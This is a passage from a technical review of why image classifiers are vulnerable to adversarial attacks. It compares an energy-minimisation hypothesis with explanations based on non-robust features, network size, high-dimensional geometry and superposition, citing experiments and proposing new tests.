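*Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* compares the frequencies a network needs to classify an image correctly with those that attacks use. For each image, the researchers trained a filter that removed as many frequencies as possible while keeping the network's answer correct. They trained another on the attacked version, this time preserving the wrong answer. For three kinds of attack on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a measure of nonlinear correlation between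 the two sets of filters ranged from 0.60 to 0.66, and for a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.63. A linear measure gave only 0.19 to 0.30.

Some of this correlation may come from the images rather than the networks. An image and its attacked version are nearly identical, so the same strong frequencies are likely to survive in both filters. The study also does not measure energy or explain why the network relies on those frequencies. It supports the general idea that attacks exploit features the network has learned to use, which is compatible with many kinds of implicit bias.

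### Which predictions held

The table sets these results against the predictions derived from energy minimisation.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The boundary lies close to a surrounded class | Failed: near halfway on typical slices of the spheres |
| Scores move toward the average away from the data | Failed on the spheres: confident errors beyond the outer class |
| Every region with a given label contains a training example of that class | Unproven, though large continuous error regions fit it better than isolated pockets do |
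| Slopes are steepest in sparse regions | Held in direction, with an uncertain size |
| Short attacks point mainly off the data (low volume-weighted energy) | Held, but a randomly oriented gradient would do the same |
| Small off-data changes have little effect (low data-weighted energy) | Failed on images |
| Lower-energy networks are more fragile | Failed: gentler slopes and thicker boundaries went with robustness |

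Low data-weighted energy should also leave a boundary's position within an empty gap to chance. Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks from five random starts and found that the distance to the boundary varied less across networks for the same image than across images for the same network. This suggests that something fixes the position fairly consistently, although the gaps between MNIST classes may not be empty.

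None of these studies tests whether rare classes have smaller robust radii. Gilmer and colleagues sampled both spheres equally, and CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class. An experiment could test this by varying the proportions of two classes and measuring the shortest attacks from each class to the other. A second comparison, with the logit threshold adjusted, would separate the effect of the boundary's shape from the effect of its offset.

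These studies also do not measure how close trained networks are to being harmonic. If a score is harmonic, the curvature of the boundary determines how quickly the score's slope changes as an input crosses it. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature, so the remaining step in testing this is to measure the second derivative of the logit margin across the boundary.

Researchers could also use the spheres to test directly whether lower energy makes the inner class more fragile. They would train otherwise identical networks with different penalties on volume-weighted energy, then run unrestricted attacks from both spheres.

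## Which other explanations fit the evidence, and do they compete with this one?

The rival explanation with the best experimental support is that networks rely on faint patterns that do predict the label, and attackers alter those patterns. It competes with the low-energy proposal because a preference for low energy would steer a network away from such patterns. Other explanations involve the size of the network, the size of the regions it assigns to each class, the geometry of high-dimensional data, and the way networks store features. Some of these could also apply to a low-energy network.

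### Faint patterns that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a useful feature as one that correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small, well-chosen change to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation. The shape of a cat's ears is probably a robust feature, while a texture too faint for people to notice may be a non-robust one.

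To test whether non-robust features are enough for classification, they imperceptibly altered each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labeled the image with that class. For example, an altered photo of a dog might be labeled "cat". To a person, almost all the labels look wrong. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with their original labels.

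| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, same target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the network can learn almost nothing about an image's label from its visible content, so the attacks must have added patterns that also occur in natural images of the target class. A little of the accuracy may come from faint traces of robust features, but a follow-up that Ilyas and colleagues cite found this effect to be small.

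The last row is the most informative about energy, although Ilyas and colleagues do not discuss it. In that dataset the visible shapes also predict the label, because every dog has the same wrong label. A network that learned from shapes would give test dogs that wrong label too, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The network's accuracy was 43.7%, so it must have followed the faint patterns on many test images. A function needs a steep slope to separate classes by a faint pattern, so a strong preference for low energy should have led the network to use the shapes. However, the attacks may have made the faint patterns more consistent than they are in nature, and so easier to learn than the shapes.

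Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two classes with Gaussian noise, and their model shows why a network might have the extra steepness. Suppose a broad feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and a faint feature averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate linear classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, so the faint feature gets 40 times the weight of the broad one. The lowest-energy classifier weights each feature by its average alone, so the broad feature gets ten times the weight of the faint one. The table scales both classifiers so that the class averages score +1 and −1.

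| | Most accurate | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 84.4% |
| Energy | 64 | 0.99 |
| Distance from class average to boundary | 0.125 | 1.005 |

A low-energy bias would mostly keep networks from relying on non-robust features, which would reduce the networks' accuracy. If networks do rely on these features, either the bias is weak or the pressure to fit the labels outweighs it.

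### Challenges to this account

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images gave a fairly robust network, which suggested that fragility comes more from the data than from the training method. This result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Robust accuracy was 42.2% for changes of up to 3/255 per pixel but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network reached 61.6%. Most successful attacks at 8/255 still exploited non-robust features, so ordinary training seems to have taught the network these features from images meant to exclude them.

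*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are. Li, Wang and colleagues trained networks on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using ordinary supervised training and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in missing parts of an image. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

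Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That weakens the claim that these features are general properties of images, but it has little effect on the energy proposal, because the proposal is about supervised training, where the features still predict labels.

### Weaknesses peculiar to one network

Some attacks do not use features shared between networks. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs and identify them by training four more networks from different random starts. If an attacked image fools the original network but barely changes the average output of the other four, the attack probably exploited a quirk of the original network. They count an attack as a bug if it shifts this average by less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes.

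They compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. For CIFAR-10 networks, the table shows what share of successful attacks were bugs.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

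Bugs are common among the smallest attacks and almost absent at the attack size researchers most often use for CIFAR-10. They also seem to occupy small regions of the input space. When Crawford and colleagues built attacks to fool one network and not the others, random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks kept their wrong label after such changes about 95% of the time. An exact energy minimiser has no isolated pockets of error, so bugs do not support the low-energy proposal.

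The SAM result is relevant to energy because flat minima limit the input gradient at the training points, at least under the conditions of Ma and Ying's inequality. SAM raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but it did not make the shared features harder to change. The average Euclidean change needed was 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues did not measure energy, so the connection between SAM and energy is a guess. If SAM did lower energy, then lower energy removed quirks from the network but did not change its reliance on non-robust features.

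### Too few parameters

A network may also be fragile because it has too few weights to fit its data gently. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\sigma^2$ is the part of the labels' variance that no function of the input can predict, and $\epsilon$ is how far the training error lies below $\sigma^2$. The theorem also assumes that the weights are not astronomically large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any gently varying function takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. A mixture of a limited number of such distributions is enough.

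The proof's main idea is a counting argument. Suppose the $n$ inputs have random labels of +1 and −1. One fixed function whose slope is at most $L$ is nearly constant over most inputs, so the chance that it matches all the labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most about $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$. This chance is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

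For example, with 60,000 examples, 100 dimensions and inputs of length about 1, a model with one parameter per example must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, ignoring constant factors. The minimum falls to about 3.2 with 600,000 parameters and to about 1 with 6 million.

This law forces up a function's maximum slope, but not its energy. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function made of narrow spikes can fit all the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient. A small network could therefore have low energy and still be very steep in places, as the proposal requires. But low energy would not be the cause of the steepness, because the law covers every function the network can represent, regardless of training's preference. The law also does not extend to the Barron norm, a measure of smoothness for two-layer networks that is closely related to the weight cost discussed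 earlier.

It is much less clear whether the law explains why real networks are fragile. Bubeck and Sellke estimate, in a discussion they call highly speculative, that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. But on CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 61.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the same architecture with ordinary training reached 0.7%. The ordinarily trained network therefore had enough parameters to be far more robust.

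Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the isoperimetry assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. For any bounded data, they obtain a weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, and another of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds in the worst case for networks of any size. The second bound is small unless the dataset is enormous. With a million examples in 20 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is about 2.

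A steep slope somewhere is not enough to predict how a network will perform on new images under attack, and Bubeck and Sellke left that connection open. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) establishes part of it. If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and mean squared training error $\hat R$, an attack of size $\rho$ can raise its training error to at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho)^2$. Its error on new data is at least $\sigma^2$ even without an attack. For example, if $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.01$ and $L\rho=0.1$, the error under attack is at most 0.04 on the training set and at least 0.25 on new data.

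A network that has memorised noise can look robust on its training images but do badly on other images. In this argument, the gap comes from the noise, not from steepness. The guaranteed gap shrinks as $L$ grows and disappears at $L\rho=0.4$. More and colleagues also recover the order $n^{1/d}$ when they consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. For functions with small error, their bound also depends on the attack size.

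### Errors near every point in high dimensions

Isoperimetry also gives a direct argument that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share $\mu$ of inputs, and let $D(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest error. This distance changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, so in Bubeck and Sellke's definition it must concentrate around its average $\bar D$:

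$$P\big(|D(x)-\bar D|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2c)},$$

where $c$ is a constant of the data distribution. At every error $D$ is zero, and so differs from its average by $\bar D$. Setting $t=\bar D$ therefore gives

$$\bar D\le\sqrt{\frac{2c\ln(2/\mu)}{d}} .$$

For Gaussian inputs of length about 1, $c$ is 1. With an error rate of 1% in 3,072 dimensions, the average distance to an error is at most 0.059, or about 6% of an input's length. This bound comes from concentration of measure, which also limits robustness on the concentric spheres and applies to both low-energy and high-energy classifiers.

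Images may escape the bound above because they vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in one CIFAR-10 class have roughly 10 to 20 dimensions. With $d=20$, the bound is 0.73, which rules out very little. But data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Under Bubeck and Sellke's rule, a 20-dimensional set of radius 0.1 behaves like a 2,000-dimensional set of radius 1.

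A comparison between networks is more convincing than these estimates. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained network misclassified 12.2% of clean images, compared with 5.9% for the ordinary one. The concentration bound on the distance from images to errors is therefore smaller for the adversarially trained network, yet that network was far more robust. So the geometry of CIFAR-10 cannot explain why ordinary networks are as fragile as they are.

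### Class regions much larger than human categories

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that the relevant dimension is that of the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample this set they start from random noise, adjust it step by step to raise the probability of the class, and stop once that probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

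$$\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal direction. If the variance is equal in 20 directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 20.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that such a set passes close to every image, including images of every other class. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with a lower ratio, down to about 250 for the most robust. In a simplified model of the set as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a $D$-dimensional space, part of the expected squared distance from a random point to the set is $(D-d)/6$. With 3,072 pixel values, this part is 510 for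 a 10-dimensional set and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one.

We suspect that some of this correlation comes from the sampling method. Random noise varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. If a confident region lies close to the noise, the search stops early and the samples keep almost all of that variation, so a short distance produces a high ratio by itself. High dimension also doesn't make a classifier fragile. In the usual mathematical sense, the confident region of any continuous classifier, including a robust linear one, has the full dimension of the input space, because it contains a small ball around each of its points.

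The measurements are evidence against a strong preference for low volume-weighted energy. If a class has a probability above 0.9, its score exceeds that of any other class by at least $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The difference between the "cat" and "truck" scores must therefore change by at least 4.4 between an image confidently classified as "cat" and one confidently classified as "truck". If both images lie within one unit of the same noise image, they are at most two units apart, so the average slope between them is at least 2.2. Low-energy scores should instead settle toward an average far from the data.

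### Overlapping features

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Natural inputs usually contain few features at once, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many together.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that encode 100 features in 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only indirectly, by using sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate a network's internal signals into features. The autoencoders reconstructed the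 signals of robust networks more accurately.

Superposition should make a network steeper. Suppose 100 feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, and the network reads each feature by projecting onto its direction. The squared gradient of each reading is then 100/20 = 5, compared with 1 if the directions did not overlap. So superposition raises both energy and fragility. This explanation supplements the margin-to-gradient account of attacks, but it contradicts the idea that low energy makes networks fragile. Gorton and Lewis's measure of superposition is proportional to the squared norm of the weights, so we can't tell from their small networks whether overlap matters apart from steepness.

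Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack on a linear network with a narrow middle layer. If $W_e$ maps the input to that layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads classes $j$ and $k$, the best way to turn $j$ into $k$ is to move the input along

$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j).$$

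The attacks found by gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. But the formula is the input gradient of the difference between the two scores, and it holds for a linear network with or without superposition, so the close match adds little to the linearity explanation. The transfer results are more specific to superposition. The share of attacks that also fooled another network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' feature arrangements became more alike.

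They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network fragile but is not necessary. They report that in Vision Transformers without a built-in narrow layer, weight decay alone can compress the representation into fewer dimensions. So a preference for small weights, without any preference for low Dirichlet energy, could cause fragility by making features overlap, much as it leads to feature averaging on clustered data.

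### Observations that would separate these accounts

The most direct test would repeat the relabelling experiment with a fixed target for each class, while adding penalties of different strengths on the input gradient. If low energy discourages networks from using non-robust features, stronger penalties should make them classify by the visible shapes, and their accuracy on ordinary test images should fall toward zero. Attacking the same networks would then show whether those that classify by shape are easier to fool at the same margin, as the low-energy proposal requires, or harder.

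Varying label noise could help separate the effect of network size from that of a bias toward low energy. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem assumes noisy labels, but the bias should operate with clean ones too. Researchers could train networks of several widths on clean labels and on partly random labels, then measure the average and largest slopes. If width reduces the largest slope only when the labels are noisy, the reduction is probably due to size.

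To test the concentration-of-measure explanation, researchers could repeat Gilmer and colleagues' spheres comparison on other artificial data. They would compare a network's average distance to an error with the greatest distance possible at its error rate. Training would be needed as an explanation only if the average fell short of that maximum, and only for the shortfall.

Salvatore and colleagues' account would gain support if the participation ratio still predicted robustness after every search had moved the same distance from its starting noise. To test superposition, one could vary the width of a narrow layer while adjusting a gradient penalty to keep relative energy constant. If networks with narrower layers were still easier to attack, overlapping features would matter for some reason besides steepness.
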